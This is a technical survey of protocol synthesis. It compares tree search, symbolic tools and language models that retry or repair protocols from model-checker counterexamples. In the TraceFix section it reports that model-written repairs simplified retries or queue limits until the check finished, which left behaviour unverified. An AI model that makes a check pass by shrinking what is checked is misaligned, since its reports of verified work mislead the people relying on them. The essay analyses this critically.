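Hui and colleagues' system, GGMS, received only the possible starting states, the possible decisions and the correctness properties. A protocol is then a table that gives the next state for each possible input. With three processes and three rounds, the number of inputs is

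$$3 \times 2 \times 3^2 = 54$$

because there are three rounds, two possible states for the process itself, and three possibilities for each of the other two processes (either state, or a lost message). Each input can lead to two next states, so there are 2⁵⁴ tables, or about 18 quadrillion. At a millisecond each, checking them all would take about 570,000 years.

Checking one table takes little work. A process can crash in any of three rounds, and its messages in that round can fail to reach any subset of the other two processes, which makes 12 possibilities. If up to two of the three processes can crash, there are at most 1 + 3 × 12 + 3 × 12² = 469 patterns of message loss. With eight combinations of starting values, the checker simulates at most 3,752 runs.

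GGMS treats the search as a game. One player chooses the protocol's next states, and an adversary chooses the starting values and the lost messages. Monte Carlo tree search plays many simulated games, repeating moves that have led to wins while still trying others. A neural network learns from these games which next state is best for each input, and those choices form the candidate protocol. Unlike a Go program, which only has to win often, a protocol has to win every possible game, so a model checker tests the candidate against every combination of starting values and crashes. GGMS then trains further on the cases that fail.

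### Mixing protocols that are each correct

Tree search alone often failed, mainly because there are many correct protocols and the network learned parts of different ones. One correct protocol might use internal state *a* to mean "leaning toward 0", while another uses *a* to mean "leaning toward 1". If the network learns to enter *a* both when every process starts with 0 and when every process starts with 1, the two cases are indistinguishable in later rounds.

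The specification also leaves some choices open. Suppose three processes start with 0, 0 and 1, and the first crashes after its message has reached the second process but not the third. The second process sees (0, 0, 1) and the third sees (lost, 0, 1). They may decide either 0 or 1, but they must agree. In other games, only one of these two inputs occurs, and either choice wins. Training on those games can therefore produce a protocol that chooses different values for the two inputs, which fails when both occur in the same game.

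To deal with this, GGMS freezes one next state when two have nearly equal probability for an input, and then continues training. If it finds that the frozen choices rule out every correct protocol, it goes back and tries another. It also begins with easy games, in which messages get lost only in the last round and the starting values allow only one decision, and gradually adds harder ones. Hui and colleagues prove that GGMS eventually finds a correct protocol if one exists for the given numbers of processes, rounds and states, provided that it correctly recognizes when frozen choices rule out every correct protocol. The proof relies on there being finitely many protocols to try, so it gives no useful time limit.

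The second task, atomic commit, has stricter rules. If any process proposes to abort, all must abort. If all propose to commit and no message gets lost, all must commit. Hui and colleagues ran each method ten times in each setting.

| Task | Processes | Crashes allowed | Tree search alone | With freezing | GGMS | Average GGMS time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic commit | 2 | 1 | 50% | 60% | 100% | 15 |
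| Atomic commit | 3 | 2 | 0% | 40% | 60% | 813 |
| Atomic commit | 4 | 1 | 10% | 20% | 100% | 413 |
| Atomic commit | 4 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 70% | 754 |
| Consensus | 2 | 1 | 90% | 90% | 100% | 8 |
| Consensus | 3 | 2 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 118 |
| Consensus | 4 | 1 | 80% | 70% | 100% | 268 |
| Consensus | 4 | 2 | 30% | 40% | 90% | 717 |
| Consensus | 4 | 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3,358 |

GGMS had the highest success rate in every setting, but some of the zeros for simpler methods may be for settings that were never tested, because Hui and colleagues did not try a method in larger settings once it had done badly in a smaller one. The times also exclude failed runs, which ended at a limit of one to four days, depending on the number of processes. Consensus with four processes and three crashes took 56 hours on average, and the slowest run finished about an hour before the four-day limit. Hui and colleagues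 guess that a faster implementation could reach eight to ten processes for some protocols, but probably not 100.

GGMS spent most of its time on simulated games rather than checking, partly because the verifier ran in parallel while the rest of the system used a single thread. The check is also small because every run ends after a few rounds. Checking took most of the time for the garbage collectors because their state graphs were far larger.

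### The protocol that GGMS found

For consensus, GGMS found protocols similar to FloodSet. For atomic commit with one possible crash, it found a two-round protocol, and Hui and colleagues know of no earlier solution to this version of the task:

1. In the first round, every process broadcasts its proposal. A process moves to state *a* if it receives a message from everyone and all of them propose to commit. Otherwise it moves to state *b*.
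2. In the second round, every process broadcasts its state. A process commits if every message it receives contains *a*, and aborts otherwise.

A lost message thus counts as a vote to abort in the first round but has no effect in the second. If a process crashes in the first round, some survivors may be in *a* and others in *b*, but no further crash can occur, so they all receive the same messages in the second round and make the same decision. If a process crashes in the second round instead, all processes received the same proposals in the first and are in the same state, so a missing message changes nothing. If a lost message counted as a vote to abort in the second round too, a process that missed it could abort while another committed.

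GGMS verified the protocol only for particular numbers of processes, but this argument works for any number. Hui and colleagues expect people to use the system this way, finding the idea in a small solution and then proving the general version.

### Two language models on the same tasks

Hui and colleagues also gave both tasks to GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro. They read the proposed protocols themselves and replied with a counterexample whenever they found a mistake. Both models solved consensus immediately by pointing to FloodSet. On atomic commit, each model sometimes succeeded on the first attempt and sometimes needed several rounds of counterexamples.

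Hui and colleagues do not report the number of trials, so the probe's success rate is unknown. A person reading a protocol can also miss an error that an exhaustive check would catch. Still, the probe suggests that a model with prior knowledge can sometimes write, in one attempt, a protocol that GGMS searched for minutes or hours to find.

GGMS, which was not trained on published protocols, took longer on atomic commit than on consensus in all four settings that included both tasks. Atomic commit may therefore be harder, which could also explain why the language models had more trouble with it. Hui and colleagues suggest that the models struggled because this version of the task was unfamiliar. Two tasks are too few to separate difficulty from unfamiliarity.

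## Language models that retry until the checker accepts

Hui and colleagues looked for errors in the language models' protocols by reading them. Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026), in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, left the checking to programs, on 794 tasks from four areas of program synthesis. Two of these areas bear on protocols: completing partly written TLA+ protocols, and building finite-state machines from LTL formulas. In each area, they compared three generators:

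- a symbolic tool made for the task, which uses no language model
- Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, which answered the same prompt over and over until the checker accepted an answer or time ran out
- GPT-5, a more capable model from OpenAI, which answered once

In both areas, each generator had ten minutes per task. Qwen received no counterexamples and no notice that earlier answers had failed, so its loop only filtered answers and did not repair them.

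### A protocol with a blank in it

The 171 TLA+ tasks are sketches, which are protocols with some expressions left blank. *Efficient Synthesis of Symbolic Distributed Protocols by Sketching*, which introduced Scythe, a tool for completing sketches, gives two-phase commit as an example. In the fragment below, `Node` is the set of all nodes, `vote_yes` is the set of nodes that have voted yes, and a prime marks a variable's value in the next state.

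```
VoteYes(n) ==
  /\ vote_yes'  = ________
  /\ go_commit' = go_commit
  /\ go_abort'  = go_abort

GoCommit ==
  /\ vote_yes   = Node
  /\ go_commit' = Node
  /\ go_abort'  = go_abort
```

The missing expression is `vote_yes ∪ {n}`, which adds node *n* to the yes voters. The grammar, which specifies what may go in the blank, allows the empty set, `{n}`, `vote_yes`, and any two permitted expressions joined by union, intersection or set difference. There are 3 such expressions with no operator, 27 with one and 486 with two, and the number of operators has no limit.

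Most of these expressions are duplicates. If there are at least two nodes, an expression's effect depends on only three binary choices: whether *n* joins the set if it was absent, whether *n* stays if it was present, and whether the other yes voters stay. So there are only eight distinct ways to fill the blank.

PolySemist, the symbolic tool in this part of the comparison, exploits such duplicates. Egolf and Tripakis (2025), in *Accelerating Protocol Synthesis and Detecting Unrealizability with Interpretation Reduction*, designed it as a CEGIS learner that treats two expressions as the same until a counterexample gives a reason to distinguish them. Suppose the protocol has only the two actions above, and the specification requires that every node votes and that a commit eventually follows. The search could then go like this:

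1. PolySemist tries the empty set. TLC reports that `vote_yes` stays empty forever. The blank must therefore produce something else when `vote_yes` is empty, which rules out four of the eight possibilities.
2. It tries `{n}`. TLC finds an endless run in which each new vote replaces the one before. This run rules out `{n}` and one other possibility.
3. It tries `vote_yes ∪ {n}`, the shorter of the two that remain, and TLC accepts it. (The other would cancel a node's vote if the node voted twice.)

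PolySemist can show that a sketch has no solution, which resampling a language model can never do. It reports this when the counterexamples rule out every way to complete the sketch. In tests by Egolf and Tripakis, it did so within an hour for 80 of 123 impossible sketches.

TLC checks a protocol for only a fixed number of nodes, and Scythe at first produced completions of two sketches that were correct for three nodes but wrong for four. Both sketches were for protocols that change the membership of a group of servers. Scythe's designers had not expected these errors, and they added a final check with more nodes.

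### Results on the sketches

PolySemist solved 140 of the 171 sketches, GPT-5 136 and Qwen 102. PolySemist and GPT-5 are practically tied, since PolySemist solved 20 sketches that GPT-5 missed and GPT-5 solved 16 that PolySemist missed. Together, the three solved 157, so Egolf and colleagues suggest running a symbolic tool and a language model side by side.

Completing a sketch is much easier than inventing a protocol, which helps explain why GPT-5 had a success rate of 80 percent with a single attempt, while Katz and Peled's searches went through millions of candidates per success. Each task leaves blanks in only one or two actions, and GPT-5's solutions averaged about 70 tokens (short pieces of text). The sketches also come from published protocols, so complete versions may have been in the models' training data.

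GPT-5 failed on 35 sketches. It ran out of tokens on one and gave a correct answer too late on another. On the other 33, TLC found a counterexample to its answer. All of GPT-5's answers fit the grammar, so these 33 failures were errors in the protocol's logic. TLC produced a trace of each error, but GPT-5 never got to use these traces.

Qwen had more trouble with the format. Of its 16,722 failed answers, TLC refuted 11,628 and another 5,063 broke the grammar. When Egolf and colleagues removed the grammar from both the prompt and the check, Qwen solved 133 sketches and GPT-5 solved 149, more than PolySemist had solved with the grammar.

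Some of the extra solutions may be useless, because a grammar can also exclude protocols that nobody could implement. In the fragment above, the grammar prevents a model from setting `vote_yes'` to `Node`, which would let one node vote for all the others. TLC would accept that update if the specification required only that a commit follow a unanimous vote.

### Hundreds of attempts, few new answers

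Qwen gave 16,824 answers in the main test on sketches, but only 7,326 were distinct. The rest, more than half, repeated an answer it had already given for the same sketch. It repeated itself even more often on three of the 42 tasks in another area, writing recursive functions. It failed all three after giving 179, 414 and 516 answers, of which 48, 7 and 2 were distinct. On the third of these tasks, 514 of the 516 attempts could not have succeeded because the checker had already rejected the same program.

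The sketches show how misleading the formula for independent attempts can be. Of the 16,824 answers, 102 (0.6 percent) were correct. If every attempt had the same 0.6 percent chance of success, Qwen would have solved about one of the 171 sketches with its first answer. It actually solved 102 sketches, at least half of them with its first answer. It averaged about 229 attempts on each sketch it never solved.

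Each attempt at a sketch is a fresh answer to the same prompt, so the attempts are independent. But as with Spencer and colleagues' model, some tasks were much harder than others, and further attempts at a hard one mostly repeated the same few mistakes. Resampling at most doubled the number of sketches Qwen solved.

PolySemist spends no time on repeated answers. Including time spent on failures, it took 204 seconds per solved sketch on a laptop processor, while Qwen took 441 seconds on an H200, a powerful graphics processor for data centers. Listing the earlier answers in Qwen's prompt might have reduced the repetition, but the list might eventually have become too long to fit.

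A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each from a list of probabilities. In *Symbolic Synthesis with Token-Level LLM Guidance* (Egolf and Tripakis, 2026), a symbolic search builds the program and uses these probabilities only to decide what to try first. The search skips programs that are equivalent to earlier ones, and it abandons an unfinished program as soon as no ending can make it correct. For example, suppose a function should insert a number into a list, but its first line returns an empty list whenever the input list is empty. The search can abandon this function because its result for an empty list will lack the number, however the function continues.

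With this method, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved 30 of 32 recursive-function tasks. On its own, the model solved none, and the best search without a language model solved 22. Egolf and Tripakis did not test protocols, but early rejection could work for them too. In the three-lock example, a search could drop a candidate as soon as the search chooses different first locks for the two processes.

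### When checking took longer than building

In the second area, the task was to build a finite-state machine that satisfies an LTL formula for every possible input. Egolf and colleagues took 433 tasks known to have solutions from SYNTCOMP, an annual competition for synthesis tools. Their symbolic tool was ltlsynt, which had solved the most tasks in the 2025 competition. In separate runs, the language models wrote their answers in AIGER, which describes a circuit as a numbered list of gates, and in SMV, which has a readable equation for the next value of each variable.

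GPT-5 solved 229 tasks in SMV and 150 in AIGER. For Qwen, the numbers were 50 and 4.

| Outcome of GPT-5's single attempt | SMV | AIGER |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 229 | 150 |
| Syntax error | 51 | 145 |
| Violated the formula | 40 | 48 |
| Checker timed out | 41 | 0 |
| Ran out of tokens | 72 | 90 |

The format made such a difference mainly because GPT-5 made almost three times as many syntax errors in AIGER. The number of answers that the checker proved wrong hardly changed.

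LTL formulas describe endless runs, so an SMV model that gets stuck, and therefore has no endless runs, trivially satisfies every formula. Egolf and colleagues closed this loophole by running the checker, nuXmv, with a setting that tests whether every state has a next state. AIGER doesn't have this loophole because every state of an AIGER circuit has a next state.

The symbolic tool, ltlsynt, did far better than either model, building solutions for 396 of the 433 tasks in 4.6 seconds on average. Egolf and colleagues then checked these solutions with nuXmv, which confirmed 354 and timed out after ten minutes on the other 42. No solution had taken ltlsynt much more than five minutes to build, so checking took longer than construction in all 42 cases.

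With the language models too, checking sometimes took longer than generating. GPT-5 produced each of the 41 unresolved SMV answers within ten minutes, but nuXmv could not determine whether any of them was correct, even when it was restarted with a full ten minutes. On some tasks, nuXmv used up Qwen's entire time limit checking the first candidate, so the loop never reached a second.

A timeout matters much less for ltlsynt than for a language model, because ltlsynt's algorithm guarantees that its output is correct. SYNTCOMP's organizers also rely on this kind of guarantee. Jacobs, Pérez and colleagues (2024) report in *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)* that the organizers check every solution but assume a solution is correct if it is too large to check, which had happened only a handful of times. GPT-5's 41 unresolved answers have no such guarantee. Even if all of them were correct,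 its total would rise only to 270.

### Why a construction can finish first

Tools like ltlsynt solve the game between a process and its environment. They compute the positions from which the process can win and choose a winning output for each. The circuit consists of these choices.

For a safety property, the set of winning positions is an inductive invariant, because every chosen output leads to another position in the set. When the tool finds a solution, it therefore also has a proof that the solution is correct. For a liveness property, the proof also needs a measure of progress.

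An AIGER file contains only the circuit's gates, without a certificate that the circuit is correct, like a semiprime supplied without its factors. To check the circuit, nuXmv has to combine it with a new automaton for the formula and find a proof from scratch, which state explosion can make very slow. If the synthesis tool also saved its winning positions, a checker would in principle have to examine only single steps.

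This is consistent with the theorem that synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, which concerns the hardest formulas. Some of the 433 formulas were too hard for ltlsynt as well, which timed out on 34 and crashed on three.

### Newer models on the same competition

The comparison was uneven. Both language models ran on much more powerful hardware than the symbolic tools, but GPT-5 had only one attempt per task, a medium reasoning setting and a limit of 16,384 output tokens, which it exceeded on 72 of the SMV tasks. Egolf and colleagues left out feedback because they wanted to know what the models could do on their own.

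Within two months, a study with newer models reversed the result on LTL synthesis. In *Natural Synthesis*, Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all 1,586 tasks from the 2025 competition. The models wrote Verilog, a standard hardware description language, and nuXmv checked their answers. With one attempt per task, GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 and Gemini 1,193. In the competition, ltlsynt had solved 1,297 with an hour per task. After up to two rounds of repair using counterexamples, GPT-5.5 reached 1,467 and Gemini 1,355.

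The study's results table lists GPT-5 at 229 out of 1,586 tasks, but GPT-5 attempted only 433 of them, so the table makes the improvement look larger than it was. It is fairer to compare 53 percent for GPT-5 with 88 percent for GPT-5.5, although the two sets of tasks differ.

Many of the 1,586 tasks have no solution. For these, the model had to write a strategy with which the environment defeats every possible process. With a single process, either the process or the environment can always win, so a checker can confirm that a task has no solution as well as confirm a correct solution. The loop can therefore end by establishing that no solution exists, which Qwen's loop could not do on the sketches. Of GPT-5.5's 1,392 first-attempt successes, 752 were on tasks with no solution.

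Schmitt and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier study to the tasks without solutions, the use of Verilog, the counterexamples and larger reasoning budgets. Counterexamples cannot explain the first-attempt results. Reasoning clearly matters, since GPT-5.5 solved 123 tasks without reasoning, 911 at the low setting and 1,287 at medium. But longer reasoning is unlikely to be the main cause, because GPT-5.5 used about 6,900 reasoning tokens per task at its highest setting, while GPT-5 had averaged about 8,900 output tokens on the SMV tasks. A better model and a more convenient language are more plausible explanations, though no experiment separates their effects. The study did not include the TLA+ sketches, so it does not show whether newer models would also beat PolySemist.

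The newer models had the biggest advantage on tasks where a short program has a huge number of states. One task is to design a circuit that waits until each of 27 clients has sent a "finished" signal, reports this, and starts again. A Verilog solution takes fewer than 20 lines. It keeps one bit per client to record who has finished, and resets all the bits when the last signal arrives. The same design works for any number of clients, but with 27 the bits can take 2²⁷ − 1 combinations of values, or about 134 million.

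On 57 tasks like this, each at the largest size in the competition, ltlsynt solved 19 and GPT-5.5 solved 41 on average.

Such programs can also be hard to check. The checker uses IC3 to look for an invariant instead of listing all 134 million values, but this search can also take too long. Schmitt and colleagues made the checks smaller by testing each guarantee in a specification separately. Even so, nuXmv timed out on a significant fraction of the tasks, so the totals may undercount the tasks the models solved.

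## Language models that repair a protocol from counterexamples

TraceFix, by Xia and colleagues, puts each of TLC's traces into the next prompt, whereas GPT-5 never received the traces of its failed sketches. TraceFix also starts from a plain-English description instead of a protocol with a few blanks. Claude Opus 4.6 both designs and repairs the protocol.

### From a description to a protocol that TLC can check

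A TraceFix task specifies the agents, the resources they share and the channels they can use to send messages. It leaves open the order in which the agents take locks, how they respond to one another and when they stop.

The model first writes a topology, which is a structured list of agents, resources and channels. A resource is either a lock or a counter for a limited stock, such as eight biological samples. A channel carries messages in one direction and in order, and the topology lists the labels those messages may have, such as `submit` or `revise`. Before TLC runs, a simple program rejects any topology with an obvious mistake, such as a channel to an agent that doesn't exist.

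The model then writes a PlusCal process for each agent, whose steps send or receive messages and take or release locks. Where an agent makes a decision, such as whether to approve a draft, the process contains an `either`/`or` choice. TLC explores both options, even if a real agent would almost always pick the same one.

TLC checks four main properties:

- No two agents hold the same lock.
- The agents never deadlock.
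- No lock is still held when the agents have finished.
- Every channel is empty when all the agents have finished.

If TLC finds a violation, the language model receives the trace, the topology and the PlusCal code, and edits the code. The cycle repeats until TLC finds no violation. This resembles CEGIS, except that the language model can repeat an earlier mistake.

### A deadlock 97 steps long

In task 3H, agents write a survey paper. Four researchers each cover a subtopic, a data analyst makes their figures, a reviewer judges their sections, and an editor assembles the paper. The seven agents share six locks and 17 channels.

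TLC found a deadlock in the first version, with a trace of 97 steps. The important part is this:

1. The data analyst answers one request from each of the four researchers and stops.
2. The reviewer tells researcher D to revise.
3. Researcher D starts its section again, sends the analyst a new request, and waits for figures.
4. The analyst has already stopped, so the request stays in the queue. The reviewer waits for D's new draft, and the editor waits for the reviewer's final approval.

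A test in which the reviewer accepted every draft would never expose this. TLC found it because the reviewer's process allowed both verdicts.

The first repair let the analyst take requests from any researcher in any order. Instead of counting requests, the analyst kept a flag for each researcher and stopped only when all four had finished. This repair left a similar fault in the reviewer, which stopped after a fixed number of approvals. The model's second repair gave the reviewer its own flags and added a message that each researcher sends when its review is over. TLC then explored 7.7 million states without finding a violation.

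### Locks were easy and messages were hard

All 48 protocols in the benchmark eventually passed, 30 of them (62.5 percent) on the first attempt. Of the other 18, eleven needed one repair, four needed two, two needed three and one needed four. Designing and checking a protocol took about ten minutes on average and cost $4.33. TLC usually took less than a second, so the language model accounted for most of the time.

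The first-attempt pass rate fell from 87.5 percent on easy tasks to 75 percent on medium ones and 25 percent on hard ones. Xia and colleagues' task inventory shows that message channels explain most of this decline.

| Passed at the first attempt | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with locks only | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Tasks with message channels | 11 of 13 | 9 of 13 | 1 of 13 |
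| All tasks | 14 of 16 | 12 of 16 | 4 of 16 |

The only hard task with channels that passed at once was a kitchen with three agents and three channels.

Xia and colleagues attribute the success on locks to familiarity, since language models have often seen the advice to take locks in alphabetical order, which prevents circular waits. For seven dining philosophers, the model used an ordered solution immediately. Similarly, Hui and colleagues saw language models solve consensus at once by naming FloodSet but have more trouble with an unfamiliar version of atomic commit. The nine lock-only tasks are less varied than they look, though. Two of the three families, one about shared code and one about a research paper, have the same number of states as each other at every size, so the model probably wrote essentially the same protocol for both.

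No equally simple rule covers messages. Whether an agent may stop depends on what every other agent might still send it, including after a failure or a rejected draft. Deadlocks led to 20 of the 29 repair attempts, and six of these occurred because a central agent stopped too early, as in task 3H.

Another seven came from choosing a message before knowing which one would arrive. In PlusCal, a label marks the start of a step, and everything up to the next label happens at once. A simplified version of the faulty code looks like this:

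```
Choose: either goto FromA; or goto FromB; end either;
FromA:  receive(channel_a); ...
FromB:  receive(channel_b); ...
```

The agent picks a branch in one step and waits for the message in the next. If it picks `FromA` and only B sends anything, it waits forever. The repair moves both receives into the choice itself:

```
Choose: either receive(channel_a); or receive(channel_b); end either;
```

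A branch is now possible only if its message has arrived. An agent whose tools let it listen on two channels at once would never have gotten stuck in the original version, so some of these seven deadlocks may have been mistakes in the PlusCal and not in the underlying plan.

Of the remaining nine repair attempts, five followed checker timeouts, three fixed syntax errors, and one dealt with a message that nobody collected.

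### Running the protocols

A verified protocol is useful only if the agents follow it. TraceFix copies each agent's PlusCal process into that agent's prompt, and a monitor rejects any operation that the topology doesn't allow, such as sending on another agent's channel. An agent that requests a lock in use is blocked until the lock is free.

To measure the effect of verification, Xia and colleagues ran 15 tasks with two versions of each protocol, one that TLC had rejected and one that it had accepted. The agents used gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each version ran three times with no injected faults, three times with one and three times with two, for a total of 270 runs. Deadlock or livelock (agents staying busy without making progress) ended 42 of the 135 runs with rejected protocols (31.1 percent) and 19 of the 135 with verified ones (14.1 percent). The average share of objectives completed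 rose from 72.6 to 82.1 percent. The difference was smallest when there were no injected faults. Xia and colleagues give no confidence interval, and 15 tasks is a small sample, so the true effect could be much larger or smaller.

The detailed example, task 6H, shows that a deadlock in the model may not appear in practice. The rejected version contained the circular wait between a developer and a test runner, and its reviewer could stop too early. Yet none of its nine runs ended in deadlock or livelock. The verified version completed every objective at every fault level. The rejected version did so only without faults, completing 79 percent of objectives with one fault and 71 percent with two.

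Xia and colleagues report that 14.1 percent of runs with verified protocols still got stuck, mainly because the monitor does not enforce the order of steps. An agent can take two permitted locks in the wrong order, or skip a reply that another agent needs, and the monitor will allow it. TLC proved that the protocol is free of deadlock, but the agents did not always follow that protocol. Xia and colleagues suggest tracking each agent's position in its process so that the monitor can reject steps taken out of order.

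A larger comparison on all 48 tasks suggests that this might not remove every failure. The comparison included a mediator that handled all locks and messages for the agents.

| How the agents coordinated | Objectives completed | Runs completing every objective | Deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol in prompts, with the monitor | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Protocol in prompts, no topology checks | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
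| Mediator | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Shared chat room only | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The mediator made coordination violations impossible, but 4.5 percent of its runs still got stuck. Some of these may have been livelocks, which TLC had not checked for. The mediator also completed fewer objectives than either of the setups that put the protocol in prompts, because it could not adapt when an agent's tool failed.

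When the agents ran on a weaker model, gpt-5-nano, average completion fell by about 15 points with the monitor or the mediator, and by 30 to 36 points with the other two arrangements. Xia and colleagues credit the verified protocol for the smaller loss. But the agents without topology checks also had the protocol in their prompts, so the comparison is better evidence that enforcing a protocol helps than that verifying it does.

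### Simplifying a protocol until the check finishes

When a check times out, the language model gets no counterexample to work from. The timeout shows only that the check is too large, and the obvious remedy is to make the protocol smaller. All five timeouts in TraceFix occurred on hard tasks with retries and many choices. The repairs lowered the limit on message queues or simplified the retries in the PlusCal model, but the simulated agents could still retry as before.

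The agents can then do things that TLC never examined. Suppose a supervisor stops after receiving four completion reports, and a technician whose machine fails sends its report again. TLC can find that the supervisor stops too early if the model includes retries. Without them, there are exactly four reports and the protocol passes. Retries caused the premature stops that led to six of the benchmark's deadlocks, so leaving them out of the model can hide one of the most common errors.

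Xia and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which they call semantic drift. The paired runtime test is consistent with it. The verified version did clearly better on tasks whose first version had deadlocked, but results were mixed on tasks whose first version had timed out, and on one of those it did no better than the rejected version.

Fixing a deadlock can also change a protocol's meaning. In task 6H, the developer originally held the code repository while using the build server. The repair removed the build server from the developer's steps. If the code had to stay unchanged during the build, the new protocol would no longer guarantee that. Checking the four properties would not reveal this loss.

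Xia and colleagues report that TLC checked every final protocol in under 60 seconds. But in an appendix, they rechecked five hard tasks with queue limits of three, five and seven messages, allowing 300 seconds per run. Four passed at every limit, while task 11H, which concerns a factory with seven agents and 16 channels, timed out at all three.

The two results for 11H probably describe different models. Slow hardware is unlikely to explain the timeout, because the inventory lists 775,000 states for the final version of 11H, about a tenth as many as for 3H, which TLC checked in 45 seconds. Xia and colleagues connect the timeout to their practice of lowering the queue limit or simplifying retries, so the fast check probably used a smaller model than the one in the appendix.

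If the queue limit is just another property to check, as Xia and colleagues describe it, lowering it should not by itself have let 11H pass. Suppose TLC finds that no queue ever holds more than two messages. Raising the limit to seven then adds no states, and the check takes just as long. For 11H to pass at a lower limit and time out at three, the lower limit must also have stopped agents from sending, or the accepted protocol must have been simpler in some other way. By the same reasoning, the four tasks that passed with a limit of three were bound to pass with five and seven, so those runs provide no new evidence.

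The claim that every task passed in under 60 seconds can therefore be true of the models TLC finally accepted, but it does not show that TLC could check 11H at the default limit with all its retries.

### A second system, with the repair loop removed

In *PAT-Agent*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar loop on 40 systems, including a car, a file system and a river-crossing puzzle. One language model plans the system from a description, and another writes it in CSP#, a language for concurrent processes. The PAT model checker then checks whether the CSP# code meets the user's requirements, which can include liveness.

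In the car example, PAT found that the car could drive with nobody inside. The owner gets in, starts the engine and gets out, and then the car drives off. Besides passing on the trace, PAT-Agent gives most weight to actions that occur near its end or occur often, and it suggests a direction for the change. Here it singles out `start_driving` and suggests tightening the conditions under which that action can happen. For a liveness failure, it suggests loosening the conditions. AutoCedar gives similar feedback on access policies.

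Zuo and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see how much each contributed.

| Version | Systems meeting every requirement |
|---|---|
| Planning and up to five repairs | 40 of 40 |
| Planning without repairs | 30 of 40 |
| Repairs without planning | 24 of 40 |
| Neither | 19 of 40 |

Repairs fixed the ten systems that planning alone had left with errors. Only one of the ten passed after the first repair, and five had passed after the second. The perfect score also depended on the choice of models, since five other pairs using the same loop got only 27 to 34 of the 40 systems correct.

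### Would starting again have worked as well?

Neither study compared repair with the same number of fresh attempts, so some of the improvement could have come from trying again. PAT-Agent's version without repairs had one attempt, while the full system had up to six.

The TraceFix results offer some indirect evidence that the traces helped. Of the sixteen hard tasks, four passed at first, and the other twelve all passed within four repairs. If each fresh attempt had the same 25 percent chance of passing, each of the twelve would have a 68 percent chance of passing within four more attempts, and all twelve would pass only about 1 percent of the time. The true figure should be even lower, because three of the four tasks that passed at first had only locks. However, some repairs passed by simplifying the protocol, and fresh attempts might also have done better if they could simplify it.

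Other studies have compared kinds of feedback more directly, and they mostly find that concrete counterexamples help more than a bare rejection. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), a model answering questions about what a machine must do reached a final accuracy of 55.4 percent with no feedback and 58.5 percent when told only that its answer was wrong. Naming the violated requirements raised accuracy to 80 percent, and adding a counterexample raised it to 98.5 percent.

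Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction*, found a similar difference for regular expressions, which are patterns that match text. With up to four attempts, a model solved 27 of 30 tasks when it was shown strings that its pattern handled wrongly, and seven when it was told only how many tests had failed. The strings came from the same tests that determined success, so the feedback revealed part of the answer. In a longer run, all 30 patterns passed these tests, but seven failed on new strings.

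Repair also depends on the quality of the counterexample. *Curriculum proof repair with learned counterexamples* (2026) gave models 118 failed attempts to repair and varied only the source of the counterexamples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 31.4 percent with the initial source and 39.0 percent with the best one.

These experiments compare one kind of feedback with another, so they don't show that repairing a failed attempt is better than discarding it. Two studies that compared repairing with discarding found that keeping the failed attempt can do harm.

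Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, tested small models on short Python problems, with up to eight retries. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 74.9 percent when it started afresh each time, and 68.8 percent when it saw its failed program and the test results. At 7 billion parameters, the two methods performed almost equally well. Models that saw their failed program reproduced it almost exactly in 33 to 68 percent of retries, compared with 2 to 14 percent when they started afresh. Seeing the failed program hurt more capable models less, probably because their failed programs were better starting points.

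Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, separated the effect of a failed proof from that of its error message. They counted how many difficult mathematics problems in Lean each model solved within four attempts.

| What the model saw in addition to the theorem | Qwen3.6-27B, of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| A request for a correct proof | 45 | 34 |
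| The error message from a failed proof | 41 | 30 |
| The failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| The failed proof alone | 18 | 14 |
| A failed proof of another theorem | 42 | 33 |

Showing each model its own failed proof greatly reduced its success, while showing it a failed proof of another theorem did little harm. Adding the error message made up for most of the damage for Qwen, mainly on proofs written in an obsolete version of Lean, but didn't help DeepSeek-Prover. Repair also uses more tokens, since the prompt has to include earlier attempts. In a longer test on 11 problems per model, repair prompts averaged over 9,000 tokens and fresh prompts fewer than 150. With the same total of 200,000 tokens, repair's solve rate was lower than that of fresh attempts by 26 percentage points for Qwen and 74 for DeepSeek-Prover. The difference for Qwen is uncertain because there were so few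 problems.

Zhao and colleagues likewise found no advantage for repair with GPT-OSS-120B at equal numbers of generations. But *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) found that on short programs, repair matched or beat five fresh attempts for three of four models, and used fewer tokens. Repair did worse for the smallest model, which had 8 billion parameters. However, the fresh attempts used a more random sampling setting, so feedback was not the only difference.

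Unlike these studies, *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) used a model checker, and it found a clear advantage for feedback. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote rules for a robot that has to visit three places on a grid in order while avoiding a moving obstacle. The robot sometimes slips sideways, so the requirements are probabilistic, such as avoiding the obstacle at least 70 percent of the time. PRISM, a model checker for systems with chance events, calculated the worst case.

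When the rules failed, the feedback listed the situations where runs were most likely to go wrong, the rule that applied in each, and the risk of each possible move. One early set of rules avoided the obstacle only 18.7 percent of the time in the worst case. The feedback showed that one rule allowed moves that could slip into the obstacle's path, and the model added a condition that forbade them.

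The final rules met every requirement on 91.3 percent of new random grids when the model received feedback, and on 77.0 percent when it started afresh each time. Both methods used about 56 calls to the model per training set. A single attempt reached 76.2 percent, so repeated fresh attempts added almost nothing. On grids with regular layouts, feedback led by a similar margin, but the results varied too much to be sure of the lead. In a task about breaking a Mars rover's resource arbiter, both methods succeeded every time. Arya and colleagues matched the number of calls but not tokens, and feedback prompts are longer, so the comparison somewhat favors feedback.

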